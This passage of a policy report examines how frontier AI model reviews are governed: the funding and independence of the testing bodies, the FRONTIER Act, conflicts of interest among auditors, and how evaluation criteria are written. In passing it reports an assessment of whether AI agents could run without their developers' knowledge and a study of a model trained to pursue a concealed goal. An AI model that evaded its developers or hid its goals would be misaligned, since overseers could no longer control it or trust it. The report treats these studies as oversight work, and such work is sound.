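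Public money avoids that problem but leaves CAISI dependent on Congress and the president. The president's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes $27 million for CAISI, and H.R. 9363 would provide $20 million a year. Representative Obernolte, who sponsors the bill, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. He proposed that amount in committee but withdrew the proposal, saying no one could yet know exactly what CAISI would need.

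Low pay makes the dependence worse. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in July that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants to recruit them for "tours of duty." IFP's cost model assumes that technical staff earn an average of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, and that senior researchers earn more under special pay rules.

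Tours of duty would bring in people who know how frontier models work, but an evaluator might spend a couple of years testing models from a company they hope to join. Federal ethics law permanently bars former officials from representing a company before the government on a specific matter they worked on, but it doesn't generally stop them from taking a job there. A waiting period of six months or a year would deal with the most obvious cases. It would also put off some good candidates unless the government paid them while they waited.

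### The line to the White House

CAISI's director formally answers to the head of NIST, who answers to the Commerce Secretary, but the White House has become more involved. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to co-manage the center about six months earlier. The administration was now planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with Commerce had shown the need for the move. In November, two former government officials told the AP that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

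Because this arrangement is informal, it leaves no record of who may instruct the testers. If a finding becomes milder between the draft and the final version, nobody can trace the reason. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA director also consults Cairncross before designating a covered frontier model, so Cairncross would manage people who produce the evidence for a decision in which he has a say. It is also unclear who is above him. In October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as AI czar. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that Clayton is also one of the four leaders of this new force, which has no statutory authority.

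ABC News reports that critics fear officials could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the tech industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has done so, but outsiders would have little chance of noticing while its reports stay private.

The case for moving CAISI closer to the White House is that it gained little from its distance. Fall reportedly received a briefing on what Anthropic's models could do, and CAISI seems to have tested one of them days before the model went offline. Transformer concludes that these evaluations had little influence on the June controls, which came out of a struggle among people the president listens to. Supporters of the move told the AP that it could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Kratsios has already told Congress that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources."

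The supporters are right that a test protects nobody if decision-makers ignore it. But CAISI could have influence without White House officials managing its staff. The president could require officials to read CAISI's written findings before they restrict or clear a model, and to explain in writing any decision that departs from them. The testers would still control what the findings say. The $27 million request is not evidence that closeness to the White House brings more funding, because the administration prepared it before Mythos came out. A much larger request for fiscal 2028 would be better evidence.

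### Britain's institute

UK AISI shows that a review body can be close to political leaders and still do credible work. It is part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. It has no regulatory powers and seems to have no statute of its own, so its legal position is about as weak as CAISI's. Ministers have already renamed it, replacing "Safety" with "Security", and moved it to another department.

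UK AISI has close ties to the rest of the government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. In September 2025, a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. Transformer reports that the institute contributes to the work of regulators and of the National Cyber Security Centre, and appears to have more influence across government than CAISI. It also seems to get more done than CAISI. OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI.

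This comparison partly supports the case for closeness. But UK AISI also has money and keeps publishing, while CAISI has little funding and publishes little. British ministers probably also have less at stake in most results, since the leading developers are mostly American or Chinese, although Google DeepMind is based in London. As far as the public record shows, UK AISI has never had a finding that a British government badly wanted to suppress. If it did, its staff would have to rely on custom and ordinary civil service protections.

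### The EU's scientific panel

The AI Office has a statute behind it, but it is part of the European Commission and has no separate leadership to shield it from the commissioners. It also promotes European AI. In early November 2026, the Commission's web page on the panel carried news that the AI Office was inviting European AI providers to present their products to a network of innovation hubs. An office that both reviews models and promotes European AI could be tempted to go easy on a European developer or be hard on an American one, and American companies may suspect bias even if there is none.

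A panel of outside experts can give a review body some distance from government and industry. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the rules for one such panel. The Commission appoints up to 60 experts after a public call, for renewable two-year terms. The panel must include one to three nationals of each EU country and of Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, provided that qualified people apply and the panel still covers the relevant fields. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these countries. The quotas keep a few large countries from dominating the panel, but they could also exclude a candidate whose country already has three members in favor of a less qualified one from another country. Of the current 60 members, 11 come from elsewhere, including two Americans and one Chinese national.

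During their terms, experts may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any interest that might compromise their independence or reasonably appear to, including relevant circumstances of close family members. The Commission publishes these declarations with the experts' CVs, so developers and journalists can check them. The ban covers an expert's own contracts but does not mention those of the expert's employer, which matters for any member whose organization tests models for developers.

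The panel's main power is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office about a systemic risk. Members may prepare one on their own initiative, but according to the regulation's preamble, it needs the votes of at least a simple majority of members, or 31 on a full panel. This protects developers from an alert pushed by one or two experts with a fixed idea, but it could cause delays in an emergency, because 31 people with other jobs would have to agree on the evidence. That evidence may be hard to get, since a request for a developer's information needs the support of a third of the panel, and the AI Office can still refuse it.

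The Commission keeps a good deal of control. It decides who gets a second term and, after consulting the chair, who works on each task. The AI Office helps run the secretariat that manages conflicts of interest. Experts get paid only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so alerts they start themselves appear to be unpaid. Experts who hope for reappointment therefore have a mild reason not to annoy the Commission, and a single longer term would remove that reason. Still, the regulation lists the grounds on which the Commission may dismiss an expert, a protection that a CAISI director lacks.

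### What US law still allows

Congress could create a similar advisory panel. Congress can no longer rely on the traditional American design for an independent agency, in which commissioners serve fixed terms and the president can dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On June 29, 2026, the US Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* ended that protection against dismissal for members of the Federal Trade Commission, and probably for members of most similar agencies.

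In March 2025, Trump had fired the commission's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He gave none of the reasons the statute required, and told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The Court ruled for him, six to three, and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the protection. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president and that officials who use it act on the president's behalf. Voters can hold the president responsible for those officials only if the president can remove them. The same argument applies to review bodies, since a director whom nobody can fire is hard to hold to account for bad tests. Roberts added that agencies free of the president often just become more subservient to Congress.

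How far the ruling applies to model review depends on what the review body does. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists three activities that the Court treats as executive power: issuing rules on private conduct, judging cases in-house, and suing in the name of the United States. A body that licensed or restricted models would almost certainly exercise executive power, so the president could remove its head at will. A body that only tested models and reported results would be more likely to fall outside the ruling, because the Court accepted that some offices may have no executive power. This is a reason to have one body test models and another decide whether to license or restrict them.

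But Congress could not count on that. Gillian Metzger, a Columbia law professor, told the ABA Journal that some of the majority's language is "exceptionally broad" and could give the president direct control over nearly all federal employees. The same day, the Court upheld removal protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition," but AI testing has no comparable history.

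Congress still has other tools, according to the Congressional Research Service. It can require Senate confirmation of an agency's head, a quorum before a board acts, or a supermajority that needs a vote from the minority party. Quorum and supermajority rules can slow or stop an agency, which would be a serious problem for a review that has to finish within 30 days.

Procedural rules look more useful. Congress could require a testing body to send each finding to the decision-maker and to congressional committees at the same time, publish a summary by a deadline, and record any outside instructions it receives. The Court has never questioned general procedural rules for agencies, though it has not ruled on requirements like these for a single testing body. The president could still fire the director, but would have to do it after Congress had seen the findings.

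### The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary

The FRONTIER Act would make one official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, responsible for most of the supervision of frontier developers. The Under Secretary would write minimum requirements for developers' risk frameworks, license the independent verification organizations and revoke their licenses, and review incident reports. The Under Secretary could also raise, but not lower, the size thresholds at which the law applies. The bill's July text, posted on co-sponsor Lori Trahan's House website, creates the office in a single line among the definitions, which has the Commerce Secretary appoint the Under Secretary.

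The proposal does well on legal basis because a statute would set out the official's duties. But the bill does not mention CAISI, so the government's testers would still lack a statutory basis.

The appointment process is weak. The President nominates Commerce's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them, but the Secretary alone would choose this one. The line sets no term, qualifications or grounds for removal. Congress could add grounds for removal, but courts might strike them down because an official who writes binding rules exercises executive power. Older Supreme Court decisions let Congress restrict the removal of some lesser officials whom department heads appoint. The Court has since narrowed that exception to officials with limited duties and no policymaking role, and *Slaughter* may have weakened it further.

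Large developers would pay fees to cover the cost of annual registration. These fees give them little leverage, because they owe them whatever the official finds. But the fees would not cover rulemaking, licensing or incident reviews, and the July text authorizes no other funds for the office.

The office ultimately reports to the Commerce Secretary, who could order a developer to suspend a model in an emergency after consulting the Under Secretary. The Secretary would be consulting someone he had appointed and could probably dismiss. Commerce also has a mission to promote economic growth, and some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to the departments of Energy, State or War for that reason, according to Transformer. Their concern applies equally to this office.

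The bill requires private auditors to show that they are independent of the AI industry and to disclose their funding. It relies on general federal ethics rules for the official who licenses the auditors and makes no special provision for that official's pay.

Its procedural safeguards are better. The Under Secretary would have to propose rules publicly and take comments before adopting them, and publish the reasons for keeping or raising the thresholds. A yearly report would go to Congress, with the first due by January 2028. But it would contain only anonymized, combined information on incidents, so Congress could not tell from it whether the office had treated one developer more gently than another.

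Senate confirmation would be the simplest improvement. *Slaughter* does not prevent it, and senators could question a nominee in public about ties to developers. But confirmation can take months, and the bill would require the main rules within 180 days of enactment. Congress would have to extend that deadline or name an official to start the work in the meantime.

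## Choosing, paying and checking outside evaluators

Even if Congress designs the Under Secretary's office well, private auditors would do most of the assessing under the FRONTIER Act, and the companies they assess would hire them. An evaluator hired this way wants repeat business, or at least access to the next model, and a developer that dislikes a report can hire a different evaluator next time.

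This can make reviews lenient without anyone lying. Suppose five honest evaluators differ in how strict they are, and developers can choose among them. Developers will tend to pick the lenient ones, and the strict ones will lose work, so the average review will become softer even if no evaluator changes its standards. Evaluators who notice the pattern may then start giving clients the benefit of the doubt. The psychologist Max Bazerman and his colleagues argued in 1997 that such bias can be unconscious, because people who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial just by trying. Two studies from other industries measured how large such effects can be.

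### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how factories got their auditors. Since 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily had been required to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the regulator.

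Under the old rules, auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certificates for false reports. Regulators, auditors and plants still all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Among plants that reported a price, the average was about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

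The sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, and the researchers randomly put about half of them under a new system. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Technical staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
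- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, many of them just below it. Under the new system, false passes were 80% less common. This difference also appeared within individual audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time, so how auditors were assigned and paid seems to have mattered more than how honest each auditor was. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut the most.

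The trial cannot show which of the four parts produced the results, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. A plant could still bribe an assigned auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and repeat readings alone would leave auditors with a reason to be known as lenient. The researchers have some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped by itself, but that evidence does not come from the random assignment.

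They also warn that the results may not apply to other sectors, and AI differs in important ways. Two laboratories measuring sulfur dioxide from the same chimney should get nearly the same number, but two honest evaluators testing the same model may get different scores if their test conditions differ. In tests of dangerous capabilities, the higher score is usually closer to the truth, because evaluators are much more likely to miss an ability than to find one that isn't there. A bonus for matching the checker's score could therefore penalize the evaluator who did the best work. It would make more sense to penalize evaluators when a checker finds a danger they missed.

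Random assignment would also be harder with AI. In the trial's first year, 42 audit firms were working in the sample, but there may be only two or three AI evaluators qualified to test for a specialized danger such as help with engineering pathogens. Developers would object to giving an unreleased model to an evaluator they had not vetted, though a regulator could vet the whole pool in advance. The plants in Gujarat probably cut their pollution because the regulator often punished violations it could prove, so an accurate report on an AI model will have less effect if nobody has the power to act on it.

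The failure of the original system does apply to AI evaluation. Certification, rotation and the threat of losing a license did not produce honest reports while plants chose and paid their auditors. Today's AI evaluators are probably far more conscientious than auditors who sold reports below cost, but a law that creates a new market for audits would attract new firms, which might be less so.

### Bond ratings after 1974

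Credit rating agencies resemble AI evaluators more closely, because there are few of them, they make expert judgments, and they have reputations to protect. They originally charged investors. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. For the four years in between, the two agencies rated the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

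*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P started charging them too, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, which lowered the issuer's interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point and saved it $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating, so a conflict of interest is a more likely explanation than a general change in S&P's methods.

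*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) views the same change more favorably. It reports that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, relative to agencies paid by investors, and that their more optimistic ratings were associated with higher later profits for the issuers. It suggests that issuers share more private information with an agency they have hired, so some of the higher ratings may have been right.

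Both effects could be real, because a rater can learn more from a client and still lean in its favor. The information argument is serious for AI because the best evidence about a model is inside the company. But it supports giving evaluators access, which a law can require without letting the developer choose the evaluator.

S&P's ratings moved by twenty percent of a category, a modest bias, even though the agency had a reputation to protect. It is hard to say whether the effect would be as small in AI. Bonds default often enough for investors to learn which agency's ratings are reliable, but an evaluator could pass a dangerous model and never be found out because nobody happened to misuse it. Reputation is therefore likely to restrain AI evaluators less than it restrained S&P.

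### Who could pay

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to pay, since funding then grows with the amount of work. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, generally asks the organizations it works for to pay market rates. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) defends this as part of building a proper industry. Apollo does not take work if the pay depends on the outcome, or accept separate grants or investments from organizations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a developer stay out of that developer's evaluation. These are good rules, but an evaluator paid by a developer still has reason to hope for another contract.

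Under a pooled levy, every developer would pay into a common fund, and someone other than the developers would use it to hire evaluators. This is close to what Duflo and colleagues tested. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes an "AI Assessment Fund", with the first money coming from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body. A fund would weaken the tie between a developer and its evaluator, but the industry as a whole would still control the money, and a company could stop contributing to a voluntary fund after a bad report. A compulsory levy run by an independent body would fix that problem. US accounting already has a compulsory levy, under which public companies and securities brokers pay a fee to fund the regulator of their auditors.

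Government funding removes the developers' leverage, but it exposes evaluators to the budget and political pressures that CAISI has faced. An evaluator that relied on one agency's contracts might also hesitate to publish a finding that embarrassed the agency.

Philanthropy avoids both problems, and it has paid for much of the independent testing so far. Tech Policy Press calls it unpredictable and insufficient, and it can also come mostly from one donor. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress and tests models, lists only two donations for October 2026 in its *Funders*. The foundation Coefficient Giving gave $22.7 million, and the other donation was $451,000. Donors can also have interests of their own. The smaller donation came through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also recommends grants to METR. The fund's main backer, the investor Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large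 funding round in 2021. There is no sign that this has affected anyone's findings, but a conflict rule that covered only payments from developers would miss this connection.

A compulsory levy looks like the best of these options for funding legally required reviews, because it provides steady money without letting a developer reward or punish its own evaluator. Philanthropy seems better suited to work that no government has asked for, such as inventing new tests.

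### METR's funding policy

METR has gone further than most evaluators to avoid taking developers' money. It has not accepted funding from AI companies. METR says its income comes from donations, except for a small part from a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office. Its donors include foundations, individuals and UK AISI.

METR's policy on donations from AI lab employees has become stricter. In an earlier fundraising post, its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation made by, or at the direction of, an employee of a frontier AI company, according to its *Why donate?*. The stricter policy has a financial cost, because lab employees are among the people most likely to have both money and an interest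 in AI risk. Barnes explained that METR has to compete with the labs for staff and that fundraising limits its hiring.

METR still accepts a lot of valuable free use of developers' models. It uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations, and it discloses this. Free access during an evaluation is hard to object to, because otherwise the evaluator would be paying the company it is reviewing. Ongoing free use for other research is more like a gift, and a developer could withdraw it.

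An evaluator that refuses a company's money may also still want to stay on good terms with it. In February and March 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without their developers' knowledge. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is unusually frank about how the need for good working relationships with the companies affected the design of the exercise and smaller judgments along the way. Any company could withdraw without the public learning about it. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting the companies' redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between them. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment.

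METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a weak and marginal claim is often good editing. The companies also had no right to approve the public report, and METR considers this an improvement on earlier arrangements. Still, if an evaluator that takes no fees makes concessions to keep its access, a ban on fees solves only part of the problem. Evaluators could risk displeasing a developer only if their access came from a law or a regulator.

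### The FrontierMath dispute

Money from a developer can damage trust even when the work is good, particularly if the public learns about it late. In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. The following month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with under 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had supported the benchmark only after OpenAI announced this result.

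In January 2025, after complaints, Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to the questions and solutions. The exception was a set of 50 problems that Epoch was still finalizing, for which OpenAI would get only the questions. The contract required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before making OpenAI's role public. It did not prevent Epoch from telling the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, but many of them did not know.

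The online post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* described the mathematicians' complaint that most people had assumed the problems and answers would stay fully private and that only Epoch would run the test. *'Manipulative and disgraceful'* (Meyer, 2025) covered the criticism of OpenAI for Fortune. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained on them, but outsiders could not check a verbal promise, and the 50-problem set that would have helped them do so was not ready.

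Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and got a score of about 10%. That did not show that OpenAI had cheated. The released model was different from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and Epoch said OpenAI might also have used more computing power, better tools or a different subset of the problems.

Epoch was free throughout to publish results for any company's model, so the failures were mainly about disclosure and ownership. An evaluator could avoid them by naming its funder before anyone contributes, refusing contracts that let the funder keep its role secret, and keeping control of the benchmark's answers. Epoch has since promised to disclose sponsorship and data access in advance. It still works for developers and lists this work publicly. Examples include a 2026 audit of FrontierMath's data for OpenAI and evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI.

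### Private auditors under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would require the biggest companies to use outside evaluators, which is now largely voluntary. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office defines a "very large" frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. It must also have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Probably fewer than ten companies meet all these conditions. Each would have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO) to continually assess whether its risk controls are adequate, including for models it uses only internally. The duty would begin a year after the government licensed the first IVO with room for a client, or 90 days after a company reached the threshold, whichever came later.

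To get a license, an applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, methods, staff qualifications and subcontractors. The Under Secretary would have to find that every element of the plan was adequate and that the applicant had demonstrated its independence from the AI industry. Expert panels could advise on granting and revoking licenses. An IVO would report at least every six months, and its lead partner would certify in writing that the report was accurate and that the firm had no conflicts of interest. If new information undermined an earlier favorable finding, the IVO would have to say so within seven days. If it found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours for a possible emergency order.

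The bill's weak point is how evaluators are paid. For the annual compliance audit, which a wider group of large developers must undergo, the bill forbids any payment that depends on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The July text has no equivalent rule for the more important IVO assessments. It requires the Under Secretary to write conflict-of-interest and funding-disclosure requirements within 180 days. Those could be strict, but the developer would still choose its IVO from the licensed firms, and nothing in the IVO section stops it from replacing one after a harsh report.

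The IVO would have to send such a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not suppress it. This would improve on most current arrangements. Another easy improvement would be to make developers explain publicly why they changed their IVO, as US securities rules require public companies to do when they change auditors.

Supporters of licensed private auditors argue that governments cannot hire enough experts or update rules fast enough to assess frontier models themselves. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made this case in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In their scheme, the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators, which compete to find better ways to achieve those outcomes. The FRONTIER Act follows this idea in part by letting each IVO propose its own methods. The argument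 about expertise is strong, given how little money and staff CAISI has.

The main objection is that firms competing for developers' business may try to win it by being lenient. The bill tries to deter this with the threat of losing the license. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if it lost its independence, departed seriously from its plan, misled the government in the plan, or failed to keep up with the technology. The same would apply if a model the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate risk controls, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had failed to make the recommended fix.

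That last ground gives an IVO a strong reason to look for problems, but it has weaknesses. It applies only if somebody discovers that a model's controls were inadequate, which may not happen before an accident. An IVO could also protect itself by recommending a long list of fixes in every report, leaving the government unable to tell which ones mattered. If there were only three or four licensed firms, the Under Secretary might be reluctant to close one. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, the four remaining large firms became very hard to replace.

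Lawsuits would not make up for this, because a licensed IVO would be immune from claims over losses from a catastrophic risk in a model it had assessed. The only exception is death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is reasonable, since no small auditor could get insurance against a billion-dollar disaster, but this immunity covers careless audits too. Capping damages for negligence instead would keep some of the pressure on auditors to be careful.

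It is also unclear who could qualify as independent of the AI industry. Almost by definition, a new IVO would get most of its income from that industry. In financial auditing, rules often treat getting more than 10% or 15% of fees from one client as a threat to independence. An IVO with seven equally large clients and no other work would get about 14% from each. Most IVOs would have fewer clients than that, so they would need other business. Consulting for smaller AI companies would create further conflicts of interest.

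The bill partly addresses this problem by requiring the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, to report every year on the number of licensed IVOs, their capacity, barriers to entry and how independent they are in practice. The GAO would also recommend changes. But the first report would be due within a year of enactment, when the licensing rules might be only six months old and developers might not yet have to hire an IVO. Congress would probably not learn much until the second or third report.

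### European rules and voluntary standards

In the EU, the AI Act allows the European Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf. Article 3 of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires the Commission to judge independence by considering whether the expert shares ownership, management, staff or resources with a provider. The Commission must also consider any contracts the expert had with the developer under review, or any other provider, over at least the 12 months before the evaluation. Experts must declare their interests and remain independent throughout the appointment.

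The Commission must examine at least the previous 12 months, but a contract within that period does not automatically disqualify anyone. This flexibility is useful because nearly every experienced evaluator has worked with developers. METR's agreements with four developers in early 2026, for example, would probably count as ties for an evaluation later that year, even though they involved no payment. However, the flexibility also means that outsiders cannot predict which ties the Commission will accept. Under the regulation, the Commission must also weigh an expert's earlier appointments by the Commission itself, a rare recognition that evaluators can become too dependent on a government.

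Developers can object to an expert, but an objection justifies ending the appointment only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the requirements. This standard should prevent companies from delaying an evaluation with weak complaints. It may also make it hard to remove an expert over a suspicious but ambiguous tie.

Evaluators have started to write their own standards. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations, has published one called AEF-1. Under AEF-1, payment should not depend on results, and evaluators should disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and be free to choose their methods. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit think tank, has a broader aim. Its co-founder, Brundage, announced it in *The Launch of AVERI* as an effort to make outside auditing of frontier AI "effective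 and universal."

AVERI proposes barring lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit and requiring everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. It would also separate auditing from consulting and impose waiting periods on people who move between auditors and developers. Someone who left a developer too recently to lead an audit could still work on a narrow technical part of it. AVERI thinks that banning pay that depends on the audit's results is not enough, because an auditor may still expect to lose future work if its findings are harsh. It called for progress by the end of 2026 toward payment systems that do not rely on the audited company.

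| Rules | Who picks the evaluator | Pay | Past or present ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Developer | May not depend on the result | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Developer, from licensed firms | No rule in the bill | "Independence" from the AI industry, with details left to later rules |
| EU, Article 3 | Commission | Not covered in the article | Commission weighs contracts over at least 12 months |
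| AEF-1 | Left open | May not depend on the result | Disclosure |
| AVERI's proposals | Developer for now | May not depend on the result, and should stop coming directly from the developer | No shares for lead auditors, waiting periods |

Only the European rules stop developers from choosing their own evaluators. That is probably the most important change in the Gujarat package that a government could copy quickly. AVERI's rules on personal finances are the most detailed, and existing organizations would have trouble meeting some of them. Epoch, for instance, invests part of its reserves in AI and semiconductor stocks, which is defensible for a research group but would be awkward for an auditor.

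### Checking the evaluators

An independent evaluator may still be incompetent, so somebody has to check its work. The easiest check is accreditation, in which an outside body examines a laboratory's staff, equipment and written procedures before the laboratory starts work. IVO licensing would be a version of this. Accreditation can exclude firms that plainly lack the skills, but it does little to ensure that they behave well afterward, and the auditors who misreported pollution in the Gujarat trial were all certified.

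Repeating the work is more informative, but for AI, a second evaluator would need the exact version of the model that the first one used and enough attempts to distinguish a flawed test from chance variation. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* notes that the same input can produce different outputs because of a model's version, its settings or chance. With only ten attempts, as in the Kimi K3 network test, one evaluator might see one success and another might see three, even if both ran the test correctly.

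Another way to check evaluators is to give them a model with a known flaw and see whether they find it. Medical laboratories take a similar test, analyzing samples whose contents only the organizer knows. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tried this with AI in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them the goal. Three teams found it. The fourth had less access to the model, so its failure may reflect that limit more than its skill. Four teams and one model are too few to show how good auditors are in general, but a licensing body could repeat the exercise every year with new models. This would measure whether evaluators can find problems, but it would show whether they would report them to a paying client only if they believed the job was real.

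Inspectors can check evaluators' work by picking some finished evaluations, reading the working papers and asking whether the evidence supported the conclusion. The most developed example is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and other companies. American companies still choose and pay their own auditors, but the PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and publishes reports on each firm.

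In its 2024 inspections, the PCAOB found that in 39% of the audits it reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The rate had been 46% the year before. At the four largest firms, it fell from 26% to 20%. These figures overstate the problem in audits generally, because inspectors choose many of the riskier ones, and a deficient audit does not mean that the company's accounts were wrong. But the first IVO inspections will probably find a rate at least as high, because frontier AI evaluation lacks the agreed standards, professional exams and two decades of federal inspections that accounting has had.

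The FRONTIER Act would allow inspections of IVOs' work but not require them. IVOs would have to keep their supporting materials for at least five years and show them to the Under Secretary on request. The Under Secretary could also order a new assessment to reproduce or validate an earlier one. But the bill sets no minimum number of document requests or repeat assessments, whereas the Gujarat auditors knew that one in five of their readings would be checked again. Rechecking a fixed share of IVO assessments would give IVOs the same warning, provided that the Under Secretary had the staff to do it.

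## Writing criteria that developers can know and the public can judge

Two evaluators can run the same test on a model, get the same score, and still disagree about whether the model is too dangerous to release if they haven't already agreed on what the score should mean. Criteria address this by stating, before anyone runs a test, which capabilities and risks a reviewer will look for and what result will have consequences.

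### From a worry to a criterion

Most worries about AI are too vague to test. The fear that AI will help criminals attack hospitals is reasonable, but a developer can't use it to determine whether a model is acceptable, and two reviewers could apply it in opposite ways. A usable criterion must specify the harm, the capability that would enable it, a test of that capability, a threshold, and the consequence of crossing it. The example below is invented, but its setting resembles the simulated company network that British and American evaluators used on Kimi K3.

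| Part | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Harm | Criminals without expert skills shut down a hospital's computer network |
| Capability | Taking over a defended network of about 20 machines without human help |
| Test | 100 attempts on simulated networks that the developer has not seen, with the model's safeguards off and a fixed computing budget |
| Threshold | Full control of the network in at least 20 attempts |
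| Consequence | Hospitals and software makers get the model 30 days before the public does |

The step from harm to capability is probably the easiest to get wrong. If criminals mostly lack a safe way to collect ransoms, rather than the skill to break in, a model could cross this threshold without making attacks more common. The criterion also needs a baseline, because a model adds little danger if it only repeats what anyone can look up. The FRONTIER Act, for example, does not count information that people can already get in similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model), so a developer probably could not excuse its model by showing that a rival's foundation model gives the same information.

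No experiment can establish that 20 successes in 100 is the right threshold, but reviewers can give a reason that outsiders can dispute. They might say, for example, that skilled human attackers succeed about that often in the same amount of time. The criterion should also state what happens when a model reaches the threshold, which Executive Order 14409 does not specify.

Some dangers are easier to treat this way than others. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that cybersecurity suits a regulatory threshold because the outcome is relatively objective, since a model either exploits an existing vulnerability or doesn't. Whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon is more contested, partly because no evaluator can test the last step by building one. Even in cybersecurity, a test can show whether each attempt succeeded, but somebody still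 has to decide how many successes are too many. The method also depends on broad agreement about the harm, which is one reason to be wary of criteria about political content.

### What to publish and what to keep secret

A developer needs to know the scope of the review, the scoring rules, the threshold, the error margin and the consequence. The test questions and answers should stay secret, because once a developer has them, a high or low score may show only that it trained the model on them. Working exploits and details of software flaws should also stay secret, at least until the software's makers have fixed the flaws, because attackers could use them.

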